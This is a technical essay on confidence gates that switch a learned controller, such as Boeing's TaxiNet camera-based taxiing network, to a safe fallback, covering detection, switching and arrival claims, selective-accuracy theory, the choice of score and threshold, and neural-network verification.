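# Confidence gates and safe-state transitions: what can be proved and what can be tested

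## What a confidence gate is and what has to be shown about it

A confidence gate is a rule for switching control of a machine between a learned controller and a simpler fallback controller. While the machine runs, a program computes a confidence score, a number meant to be high when the learned controller is likely to be right. The learned controller acts as long as the score passes a threshold. Otherwise the gate abstains, meaning it hands control to the fallback controller, which is meant to bring the machine into a safe state. A safe state is a condition the machine can stay in without unacceptable risk, such as a vehicle being stopped out of traffic.

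Engineers want such a device because they cannot check a large neural network the way they check ordinary aircraft software. The avionics standard DO-178C asks developers to show that a program does what its requirements demand and nothing else. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020), of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, argues that they cannot show this for a neural network because nothing in its code traces back to a requirement. He therefore leaves the network unverified and surrounds it with monitors and switching logic that engineers can verify, an arrangement called Simplex. He notes that this helps only if the monitors and the backup are simpler to verify than the network.

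### One cycle of the gate

In each cycle, the learned component receives an input x, such as a camera image, and computes an output, which comes with a score c(x). The gate compares this score with a threshold τ. If c(x) ≥ τ, the learned controller acts; otherwise the fallback does. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) uses an uncertainty score, so the robot acts when the score is low, but the rule is the same apart from the change of sign.

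Designs differ in where the score comes from. Some designers take it from the network's output probabilities. Others train a second network to reconstruct the input image and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning, and others compare the network's answer with GPS and inertial sensor readings. Designs also differ in what happens after the network abstains. The system may stop immediately, slow down, or just take another picture. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), control never returns to the network once the gate has triggered, whereas Cofer's aircraft can recover from a temporary stop.

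### An aircraft that taxis by camera

The running example is TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A camera on the aircraft's right wing faces forward along the runway or taxiway. A neural network estimates the cross-track error and the heading error from each image. The cross-track error is the aircraft's sideways distance in metres from the centre line, and the heading error is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's axis and that line. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft.

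*SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for verifying networks by sampling, includes the TaxiNet benchmark, in which a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's cross-track position p and heading θ, and the rule φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ sets the steering angle φ. If the aircraft is 5 m off the centreline and turned 10 degrees away from it, correct estimates give −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees, which steers it back towards the line. The rule uses only these two estimates, so if the network outputs zero for both, the aircraft rolls straight ahead wherever it is.

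So the network is the part to worry about, as an experiment by Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) confirms. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, they collected cases in which an early version of TaxiNet strayed from the line in a flight simulator. When they replayed these cases with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement.

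A change in weather can make the estimate worse. Sinha and colleagues trained their own network for the same task on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and simulated 20 runs in which rain began after 20 seconds. The estimates got worse as soon as the rain began, and all 20 aircraft ran off the runway.

Auto-taxi work has since moved to real aircraft. Boeing (2025) described trials with a Cessna Caravan at a NASA facility in California, where the pilots on the flight deck kept their hands mostly off the controls. Boeing is also studying an auto-taxi concept with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in which the crew is the fallback, monitoring the system and able to disconnect it at any time. This section is concerned with the harder case of a fallback that has to work without a person.

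### Detection, switching, arrival

A gate reliably produces safe-state transitions only if three claims are true. The detection claim is that the gate triggers whenever the system is beyond the limit of its competence. The switching claim is that control always passes to the fallback when the score is on the wrong side of the threshold. The arrival claim is that the fallback, once in control, reaches a safe state in time and stays there. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and in each case the aircraft runs off the pavement.

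If the aircraft's own shadow falls across the image on a bright afternoon, the network might misplace the centre line by several metres while its confidence score stays high. This would be a detection failure, because the switch and the brakes work but nothing triggers them. Fremont and colleagues found the weakness to shadows in TaxiNet, which had no gate in their tests. The score's failure to react is hypothetical.

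Now suppose it rains and the score drops as it should. In Cofer's design, a contingency manager turns the monitors' readings into a NORMAL, SLOW or HALT command. If a logic error keeps the command at NORMAL, the switching claim is false, even though detection worked and the brakes would have worked.

That claim also has to match the rule as built. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, add a run-time check to TaxiNet. If the check fails once, the system takes another picture, and it aborts only after a set number of consecutive failures. For this gate, one has to prove that the full run of failures leads to the fallback, because a single failure does not.

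An arrival failure can happen even when the gate triggers correctly and the brakes come on at once. Suppose the aircraft is 5 m from the line at that moment and turned 10 degrees away from it. If the taxiway ends 8 m from the line, the aircraft has 3 m of sideways room, which it uses up after rolling 3 / sin 10° ≈ 17 m. If it needs 25 m to stop on a wet surface, it leaves the taxiway with its brakes locked. Whether the fallback succeeds therefore depends on where the aircraft was when the fallback took over. Sinha and colleagues restrict normal driving so that there is always a path into a recovery set, a set of states the fallback can keep safe without the camera. The choice of fallback also matters. When Gaus and colleagues replaced a robot's "stop and wait" with "drive straight on" in a deliberately simple simulation, collisions rose substantially, although the scores were the same.

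### Where competence ends

The detection claim refers to a limit of competence, which has to be defined in a way that allows for some error, because camera estimates are never exactly right. The competence boundary is the limit of the conditions in which the learned component's errors stay within the bound that the rest of the system tolerates. Sinha and colleagues set the bound at 7 degrees of heading error and 1.3 m of cross-track error, and they design the controller to keep the aircraft on the runway under any error up to that size.

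The boundary therefore depends on both the network and the controller. The run-time check of Păsăreanu and colleagues looks for errors above 5 degrees or 1.0 m. An estimate that is 1.2 m out would be within competence for Sinha's controller but misbehaviour for that check, and neither classification would be wrong. A wide tolerance means the controller must always drive cautiously to allow for larger errors, while a narrow one triggers the fallback more often.

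(The tolerated error is easily mixed up with limits on where the aircraft itself may be. Boeing's requirement was to stay within 1.5 m of the line; Păsăreanu and colleagues count an accident at 8 m or at a heading error of 35 degrees. Those are limits on the aircraft, and an aircraft can respect them for a while on bad estimates.)

The competence boundary can differ from the point at which inputs start to look unusual, though people often confuse the two. In the TaxiNet tests, performance was very good at noon, the brightest time of day, but poor between two and three o'clock under a cloudless sky, when the images were still bright and clear. The afternoon fluctuations vanished when the simulator's shadows were switched off. Tyre marks painted onto the runway had a negligible effect, although a person would notice them at once. A statistical measure of distance from the training images might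 do better than the human eye here, but it would still measure distance rather than error, which is the quantity of interest.

Competence can also be confused with the operating conditions that a manufacturer declares. It depends on what the network actually does, whereas the declared conditions record what the designers intended. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions under which the product is designed to work as intended, with an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the machine-learning part. These descriptions can be quite specific. The taxiing example in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft moving at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind.

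A system's operating regime and its competence boundary can differ widely. Fremont and colleagues simulated roughly 4,000 TaxiNet runs inside its nominal operating regime, drawing the time at random from daylight hours, varying cloud and rain, and starting the aircraft up to 8 m and 30 degrees off the centerline. The aircraft got within 1.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stayed there in only 55.2% of runs, and it left the runway in 9.1%. A gate that checked only the time and weather against the declared range would have let all of these runs proceed. Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 83% and cut runway departures to 0.6%, which moved the competence boundary within an unchanged operating regime.

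### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence for any one of the three claims may be a proof about a model, a statistical bound over a stated population, or a record of passed tests. These kinds of evidence are often described in similar terms ("verified", "guaranteed", "validated"), but they leave quite different questions unanswered.

A proof about a model is certain only for that model. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of error probabilities measured on 11,108 images. They then used a model checker, a program that works through every possible course of events in a model, to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The calculation assumes that the mix of incoming images stays fixed and that the 11,108 images represent it. If it rains and none of those images showed rain, the result is still correct for the model but no longer describes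 the aircraft.

A statistical bound is calculated from a sample, without describing the network's inner workings, and holds for the population from which the sample came. The TaxiNet trial in *SAVER* starts the aircraft 5 m and 10 degrees off, adds random noise to every pixel, and tests whether the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of being within 1 m of the line after 100 m. Estimating probabilities to within ε = 0.1, with at most a β = 0.001 chance of a larger error, requires n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²) by a standard inequality, which comes to 381 samples. The aircraft did not meet the 90% requirement. This result is reliable for that starting point and that noise, but it does not cover shadows. The guarantee from conformal calibration, which Sinha and colleagues use to bound missed triggers, likewise weakens when the conditions of use drift away from those of the sample.

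Passed tests are the evidence closest to the real machine, but they prove the least. Cofer demonstrated his architecture at four in the afternoon with a network trained only on morning images, and at noon with one trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened both times, which shows that the gate worked on two occasions the demonstrators chose. A failed test is far more informative, because one counterexample refutes the claim that the gate always triggers. Tests give a statistical bound only if the testers draw them at random from a population they have named. Fremont and colleagues did this with their simulated runs, so their bound applies only to the simulator.

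Different claims allow different kinds of evidence. Switching logic is a small piece of conventional software, and Cofer's team generates it from a formal specification together with a proof of correctness. Arrival can also be proved, given braking distances, which have to be measured. Detection is harder because nobody has an equation for what a camera will record, so the evidence is nearly always data.

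### Missed triggers, false alarms and coverage

A gate can make two kinds of error. A missed trigger occurs when the gate lets the controller act in a case beyond the competence boundary. A false alarm occurs when it abstains in a case within the boundary. Coverage is the share of all cases in which the gate lets the controller act.

Real counts are available for TaxiNet. Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted heading into three classes (left, straight, right) and tabulated the network's answers twice, once for all images and once for those that passed the run-time check. Subtracting one table from the other gives the images on which the gate abstained. If a wrong heading class counts as an error beyond tolerance, the result is this:

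| | Gate lets the network act | Gate abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading class right | 6,935 | 840 (false alarms) | 7,775 |
| Heading class wrong | 2,190 (missed triggers) | 1,143 | 3,333 |
| Total | 9,125 | 1,983 | 11,108 |

Coverage is 9,125 out of 11,108 images, or 82.1%. The false alarms are 11% of the images that the network classified correctly. The 2,190 missed triggers are 20% of all images, 24% of those on which the network acted, and 66% of those on which it was wrong, so a single percentage can mislead badly. The detection claim concerns the 66%, which means that the check lets through two errors in three, although the network's remaining answers are more accurate (76% right, compared with 70% without the check).

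The table is somewhat unfair to the check, which its designers built to detect errors above 5 degrees or 1.0 m, not wrong classes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses the same division of headings and puts the borders between classes at about 11.7 degrees either side of straight ahead. Near either border, an error of one degree can put an estimate in the wrong class.

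For a moving aircraft, it is often better to count missed triggers and false alarms per run than per image, because timing matters. Sinha and colleagues count a missed trigger when the error leaves its bound before any alarm has sounded, even if an alarm comes later in the same run. They count a false alarm when the fallback takes over in a run where the error never leaves its bound.

A gate has no missed triggers if its threshold is so high that no score passes. In the table, such a gate would move all 3,333 wrong answers to the abstaining column, but it would also move all 7,775 right ones, so coverage would be zero. Sinha and colleagues note that a monitor that always raises the alarm would satisfy their own safety theorem, but they dismiss such a monitor as "not useful". A missed-trigger rate therefore means little without the coverage or the false-alarm rate.

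False alarms can also be a hazard, since an aircraft that stops on a runway for no reason is an obstacle to the next one. Cofer's SLOW command is meant for this situation. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors a little longer to settle before a decision on a full stop is needed.

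## When a confidence score is good enough to gate on

A perfect confidence score would rank every wrong answer below every right one, and the designer could simply set the threshold between the two groups. With real scores the groups overlap, so the designer must accept some false alarms to avoid missed triggers. The better the score ranks wrong answers below right ones, the fewer false alarms this requires.

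### How the common scores work

The final layer of an image classifier outputs one number z_k for each class k. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1: p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The simplest confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, called the top softmax probability. The margin is the difference between the largest and second-largest probabilities. The entropy, −Σ p_k ln p_k, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. Entropy measures uncertainty, so the gate acts when entropy is low.

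These scores can rank the same two images differently. Suppose a network classifies headings as left, straight or right. It gives one image the probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and another 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The top probability is the same for both. The second image has the larger margin (0.55 against 0.45), which indicates more confidence, but the first has the lower entropy (0.75 against 0.82), which also indicates more confidence. With only two classes, all three scores would rank images in the same order, because each would depend only on the larger probability.

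Other scores need several predictions for the same input. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this when the network is in use. The same image passes through the network many times (30 in the robot study by Gaus and colleagues), and the score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities or the variance between passes. An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points, and the score is how far their answers differ. This also works for a network like TaxiNet, which outputs a distance in metres rather than class probabilities, because the standard deviation of the members' estimates can serve as the score.

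The extra predictions take computing time, and it is not clear that they help much. Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) reports 0.9230 for the top probability, 0.9233 for entropy and 0.8224 for a score based on distance from typical training images, all from one network on one standard dataset of small photographs. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) reports 201 evaluations of a score based on whether the answer stays the same under slight rotation, blur and similar changes. On clean images, this score detected errors less well than the top probability in every family of networks and took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

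The evidence on ensembles is mixed. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reported that neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout consistently beat the top probability in tests on six medical image datasets. Rabanser and Papernot, however, got their best ordering from ensembles of five networks (*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, 2025).

A score that takes little compute can also fail badly when something misleads the network. When Kalita and Singh altered images slightly to fool the classifier, the top probability separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.37, meaning it was usually higher for the attacked ones. Their consistency score reached an AUROC of 0.83.

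### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match the frequency of right answers, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. A gate does not need a calibrated score, because it only checks which side of the threshold the score is on.

A network that is right on 70% of images and always outputs a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but a gate using that score can only accept every image or none. Squaring every value of a score that orders answers well destroys its calibration, since 0.9 becomes 0.81, but if the designer squares the threshold too, the gate accepts exactly the same images as before. Rabanser and Papernot make the general point that recalibrating scores without changing their order leaves the accepted set unchanged at any given coverage.

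(The most popular recalibration method, temperature scaling, is a slight exception. It divides all the z values by a constant T before the softmax, and with three or more classes this can swap two inputs. In an example of theirs, one input leads another by 0.576 to 0.512 at T = 1 and trails it by 0.411 to 0.428 at T = 3. They argue that such swaps need finely tuned values, and in their tests temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly improved the ordering.)

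They also use a formula for the best accuracy that any ordering could achieve. If a network is right on a fraction a of all inputs, a perfect confidence score lets the gate accept that fraction without error. If the gate accepts a larger fraction c, the accuracy among accepted cases is at most a/c. In the TaxiNet table above, the network was right on 7,775 images and the gate accepted 9,125, so the ceiling is 7,775/9,125, or 85.2%. The actual accuracy was 76.0%. The ceiling is below 100% because of the network's mistakes, and the remaining nine-point gap comes from the gate accepting the wrong images.

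Theory supports the preference for ranking. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) considered three design goals: the lowest total cost, the most coverage for a given error rate, and the lowest error rate for a given coverage. They proved that the same kind of rule is best for all three, and that the score it uses only has to rank inputs by expected loss. The designer still has to find the threshold separately.

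### The Confidence Gate Theorem

If a score orders answers well, raising the threshold should make the accepted answers more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states exactly when this happens. The paper covers recommender systems, advertising auctions and hospital triage, but the mathematics applies to any gate.

Let acc(X) be 1 if the system's answer on input X is right and 0 if it is wrong. The selective accuracy at threshold t is the expected accuracy among accepted inputs,

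SA(t) = E[acc(X) | c(X) ≥ t],

and the coverage is φ(t) = P(c(X) ≥ t). The theorem states that SA(t) never falls as t rises if and only if the score has no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a band of scores in which answers are more accurate, on average, than all the answers above the band taken together. Formally, for every a < b,

E[acc(X) | a ≤ c(X) < b] ≤ E[acc(X) | c(X) ≥ b].

The proof takes a few lines. Choose two thresholds t₁ < t₂. The inputs accepted at t₁ are those accepted at t₂ plus those in the band between the two thresholds. Let B be the accuracy in that band and w = φ(t₂)/φ(t₁) the share of accepted inputs that lie above it. By the law of total expectation, SA(t₁) is a weighted average:

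SA(t₁) = w · SA(t₂) + (1 − w) · B.

Raising the threshold from t₁ to t₂ makes the accepted answers less accurate exactly when B is higher than SA(t₂), because that is when the average is also higher than SA(t₂).

An inversion, where raising the threshold makes the accepted answers less accurate, is easy to construct. Suppose a network processes 1,000 images and is right on 60% of the 200 with low confidence, 90% of the 300 with middling confidence and 85% of the 500 with high confidence. With no gate, it is right on 815 images, or 81.5%. Rejecting the low band raises accuracy to 86.9% (695 of 800). If a designer then responds to an incident by raising the threshold to reject the middle band too, accuracy falls to 85% (425 of 500).

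The number of wrong answers that pass the gate still falls, from 185 to 105 and then to 75. Raising the threshold can never increase this number, whatever score is used, because a stricter gate accepts only a subset of the answers it accepted before. The inversion shows in how many right answers are lost, since the last step stops 270 of them along with 30 wrong ones.

Doku adds a stronger condition, rank alignment, which requires inputs with higher scores to have at least as high an expected accuracy as inputs with lower scores. Rank alignment implies that there are no inversion zones, but the reverse does not hold, which can matter in practice. Suppose the 100 lowest-scoring cases are 80% correct, the next 100 are 70% correct, and the other 800 are 95% correct. Selective accuracy rises steadily with the threshold, from 91.0% to 92.2% to 95%, so the theorem's condition holds. But a gate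 that rejects the 100 lowest-scoring cases has 92.2% accuracy, while one that rejected the 70% group instead would have 93.3% at the same coverage.

Doku calls these conditions "straightforward" and writes that "they essentially require that confidence means what it should". That seems right, since the theorem is a fact about weighted averages. He sees the theorem as useful for a test before deployment, which sorts held-out cases into bins by score and looks for bins whose accuracy is out of order. In an early analysis of advertising data, a score with hand-set weights had more purchases in its low tier than in its middle tier. A simple statistical model fitted to the same inputs removed this inversion.

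### Missing data and missing context

On hospital records, Doku's gate passed the test. He used 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database, and a model that assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. Selective accuracy rose at every step:

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
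| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The figure in the last row looks the most impressive, but it covers only about 90 stays, so one more mistake would lower it by about a percentage point. The other 99.1% of stays go to a human reviewer. A hospital might accept this because reviewers already handle all the cases, but an aircraft that handed over to its fallback on 99% of images would be unable to taxi.

The MovieLens experiment went differently. Doku trained a model on the earlier ratings in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, to predict the later ones. His confidence score was the number of past ratings for the user or for the film, whichever was smaller. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points. Abstaining on 15% raised it to 1.028 and abstaining on 25% raised it to 1.035, both higher than with no gate.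 Rejecting a random 25% gave 1.028.

Doku explains the difference by splitting what the model has to predict into f(x) + g(x, t), plus noise. The first part, f, is stable, such as a person's general taste in films. The second, g, varies with time or with circumstances missing from the model's inputs. Uncertainty about f, which he calls structural, comes from missing data, and a count of past ratings tracks it well. Uncertainty about g, which he calls contextual, comes from missing context. A count can miss this uncertainty, because the taste of a user with 500 old ratings may have changed since.

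When he held out all of some users' ratings, so that the problem really was missing data, the same kind of count worked. The error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 as the gate abstained more.

For a taxiing aircraft, missing data might mean that few training images show the runway from 8 m off the centre line. Missing context might mean that the camera mount has shifted by two degrees. Each image would still look ordinary, so a score based on similarity to the training images would stay high even though every heading estimate would be off by about two degrees.

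Resetting the threshold does not help much in such a case. When Doku re-estimated it on each recent block of MovieLens ratings, the average error at 15% abstention was slightly higher than with the old threshold (1.032 against 1.028). Changing the score did help. Using disagreement among five models lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001 at 25% abstention, although the error rose slightly at one point along the way. A score based only on the recency of the ratings also did better than the count. Adding the count to the recency score made it worse, because the count dominated the combined score.

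The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is weak. As Doku acknowledges, the failure under missing context appears mainly in one dataset, and he ran every test on stored data. The failure is also small, since abstaining on 25% of the later ratings left the error only 0.008 of a rating point higher than with no gate. And he classes the hospital data as structural mainly because the accuracy curve rose smoothly, which is what the classification was supposed to explain.

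### Seven scores on a robot's perception

Gaus and colleagues asked how much the choice of score matters when a robot has to decide whether to act. They used three datasets of sensor recordings, from which a network recognises human activities. The fully trained network was right on about 46% of test samples in GTEA (20 classes), 63.5% in EGO4D (7 classes) and 96.5% in iAssist (8 classes).

They began by asking how good the network has to be before its score is any use. They trained the same design on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the data, three times each, and measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. They counted the score as useful once the correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and varied little between them. This happened at an accuracy of about 33% on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist. (Gaus and colleagues call this level "competence", but it is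 an average accuracy over a dataset and not the competence boundary, which separates some operating conditions from others.)

These levels do not transfer to other tasks, and the paper does not claim that they do. An accuracy of 60% was enough on two of the datasets but too low on the third. Being reliably above zero is also a modest standard. On GTEA the full network was well past its 33% level, yet with half the frames deleted from each recording, gating did not reduce its error at all.

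The comparison covered seven scores: four computed from a single pass (entropy, margin, least confidence and a variation ratio), two from Monte Carlo dropout and one from an ensemble of three. On EGO4D, their AUROC values ranged from 0.647 to 0.673. With thresholds set to give equal coverage, gating on any of the other six scores gave the same decision to act or defer as gating on softmax entropy in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases. Agreement among the single-pass scores is not very surprising, since all are functions of the same probabilities, but the dropout and ensemble scores also agreed closely with entropy, though they could have differed.

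So on data like these, a designer may as well use the score that takes the least compute, though it still isn't a good one. An AUROC of 0.67 means that when a right answer is paired at random with a wrong one, the wrong answer scores at least as high about a third of the time.

The choice of threshold mattered much more than the choice of score. Acting only on the most confident 10% of EGO4D cases cut the error among executed actions from 36.5% to 19.9%, while switching from entropy to margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. At 10% coverage, the gate still lets through about 5% of the network's errors (missed triggers) and blocks about 87% of its correct answers (false alarms).

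The study also simulated a robot going left, right or straight on through a narrow passage. The collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 as the gate became more permissive. When the robot acted on its own 40% of the time, four different confidence scores led to very similar collision rates. The simulation assigned the seven activity labels to the three manoeuvres by arithmetic on the label numbers, so it shows how errors lead to collisions in a toy world, but its rates are not estimates for any real robot.

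### Damaged inputs and new categories

Gaus and colleagues tested two ways in which a robot's input can differ from its training data. In one, they damaged recordings of familiar activities by deleting frames, adding noise or shuffling the order. Uncertainty still correlated with error, at about 0.30 on average. On EGO4D with half the frames missing, a threshold fixed on clean data reduced the error from 38.8% to 11.5%. However, the gate may have accepted very few samples. The test protocol did not record how many damaged samples it accepted, and 11.5% is well below the error among the most confident tenth of clean samples.

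In the other version, they left a random fifth of the activity classes out of training and checked whether uncertainty was higher on those classes than on the familiar ones. The AUROC for telling new from familiar was 0.49 on iAssist, 0.42 on GTEA and 0.35 on EGO4D. The researchers call the results near chance overall, but say the EGO4D figure is well below chance. On that dataset, the network gave the unknown activities an average top probability of 0.738, compared with 0.663 for the ones it had learned. A gate on that score would have handed control to the network more readily on the unknown activities, which it had no way to label correctly.

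According to the researchers, this happens because new activities share movements and visual features with known ones, so the network confidently assigns them to the nearest known class. When they held out the rarest classes instead, which resemble the others less, the EGO4D figure rose to 0.67. Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, leaving none for "none of these". A score can therefore be adequate for separating easy familiar cases from hard ones but useless for detecting unfamiliar ones.

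### Choosing the threshold by cost

Since the threshold matters so much, a designer needs some way of choosing it. Gaus and colleagues suggest minimising the expected cost per decision,

J(τ) = C_err · Risk(τ) · Cov(τ) + C_def · (1 − Cov(τ)),

where Cov(τ) is the coverage at threshold τ, Risk(τ) is the error rate among accepted cases, C_err is the cost of a wrong action and C_def is the cost of deferring to the fallback. The designer supplies the two costs, measures risk and coverage on labelled validation data, and tries out thresholds.

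Applied to the 1,000 images with the inversion, with the cost of deferring set to 1, the formula gives:

| Gate accepts | Coverage | J if an error costs 2 | J if an error costs 5 | J if an error costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 0.37 | 0.93 | 3.70 |
| Middle and high bands | 80% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.30 |
| High band only | 50% | 0.65 | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

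If the penalty for an error is small, it is best to act at every confidence level. At a penalty of 5 it is best to reject the low band, and at 20 it is best never to act. Accepting only the high band is not the best choice at any penalty, because the middle band is more accurate and so is worth accepting whenever the high band is.

The same answer follows from a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 and that Franc and colleagues restate, which is to abstain on an input when the expected loss from answering is greater than the loss from abstaining. If an error is 20 times as bad as deferring, acting is worthwhile only where the chance of error is below 5%. A designer who applies Chow's rule directly, by setting the threshold at a confidence of 0.95, needs calibrated scores, so that 0.95 means a 95% chance of being correct. Calibration isn't necessary if the designer instead chooses the threshold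 by testing several on labelled data.

The formula assigns the same penalty, C_def, to every deferral, and Gaus and colleagues note that it leaves out failures of the fallback. The constant penalty is a serious limitation for an aircraft, because the consequences of abstaining depend on its position and speed.

### Good ranking and missed triggers

Selective accuracy and rank correlation are averages over a sample of cases, so they can hide a group in which higher confidence goes with more errors. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found such a group in CelebA, a set of face photographs that a network had to classify by hair colour. As the gate abstained more, accuracy rose overall but fell for the group on which the network was already least accurate. The networks they studied had learned shortcuts, such as guessing hair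 colour partly from gender, and were confidently wrong where the shortcut failed.

Afternoon images could be such a group for a taxiing aircraft. If they make up 5% of the validation set, a score can pass Doku's test on the whole set even if, on those images, it tends to be higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones. Checking each group separately would reveal this, but only for groups the designers thought to label.

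Even a score that passes in every group may let many errors through. Doku's conditions describe how accuracy changes as the threshold moves, but they don't limit the share of errors above it. For example, a score that is the same for every input meets both conditions, since no input scores higher than another, yet a gate with a threshold below that score misses every trigger. Limiting the share of errors requires either a statistical bound computed from labelled failures or a proof about the score.

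## What can be proved about a learned confidence score

A trained network is a fixed formula that always produces the same score for the same image. A program called a neural-network verifier can therefore, in principle, work out how the score behaves on infinitely many images at once. It takes in the network, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have everywhere in that region. It returns either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which it fails. If the verifier runs out of time, it returns no answer, which is not evidence for or against the property.

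Three properties are especially useful for a confidence gate. The decision to act or abstain should not flip when the input changes slightly. Confidence should stay below the threshold throughout a region of unfamiliar inputs. Two nearly identical inputs should not get confident but contradictory answers.

### Bounds, splits and exact search

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses an example network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units. Each unit applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The output is h₁ + h₂. Suppose this output is a confidence score, the gate acts at 2.5 or above, and every input in this range is unfamiliar. The property to prove is that the score stays below 2.5.

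Bound propagation pushes ranges through the network layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 3. That is too loose to prove the property, although the property is true: h₁ reaches 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then h₂ is 0. The separate ranges have lost this connection. (Athavale and colleagues propagate zonotopes, shapes that keep track of how the units depend on the same inputs, but for this network they also get 0 to 3.)

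The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2. Both cases stay below 2.5, so one split completes the proof.

Exact solvers look for a counterexample directly. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) extends one such solver, Marabou. Marabou treats each unit's value as a variable and the network as a set of equations. It then adds the opposite of the desired property as a condition and searches for values that satisfy both the equations and the condition. If none exist, the property holds. But each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰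 cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds make the search feasible by ruling out most cases in bulk.

### The scale reached in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks.

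The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. It combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. A deliberately simple entry that used bound propagation without branch and bound found 544 proofs.

The 94% is not a success rate for networks in general, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems and the time limits. Network size is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which allowed just one pixel to change. A collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden units appeared in 186 problems, some of which used wide ranges of its five inputs.

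Image networks are still hard to verify, even when they are trained to make verification easier. In one benchmark of 60,000 verification tasks on six such networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 tasks unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. One of the networks classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer correct for only 66.0% when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. Another network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer correct for 35.5% when pixels could change by up to 8/255.

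### The Lipschitz test

The simplest proof about a score requires only a limit on how steeply the score can change, and no search. A Lipschitz constant L provides this limit, because the scores of any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Suppose an input has a score of 0.62, the threshold is 0.50, and L = 4. The score must fall by 0.12 to reach the threshold, so any input with a score that low is at least 0.12/4 = 0.03 away. The gate therefore acts on every input within 0.03 of this one.

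The same calculation certifies abstention. An input with a score of 0.42 is 0.08 below the threshold, so the gate abstains on every input less than 0.02 away. The guarantee covers both accidental and deliberate changes, since it holds for every input within that distance.

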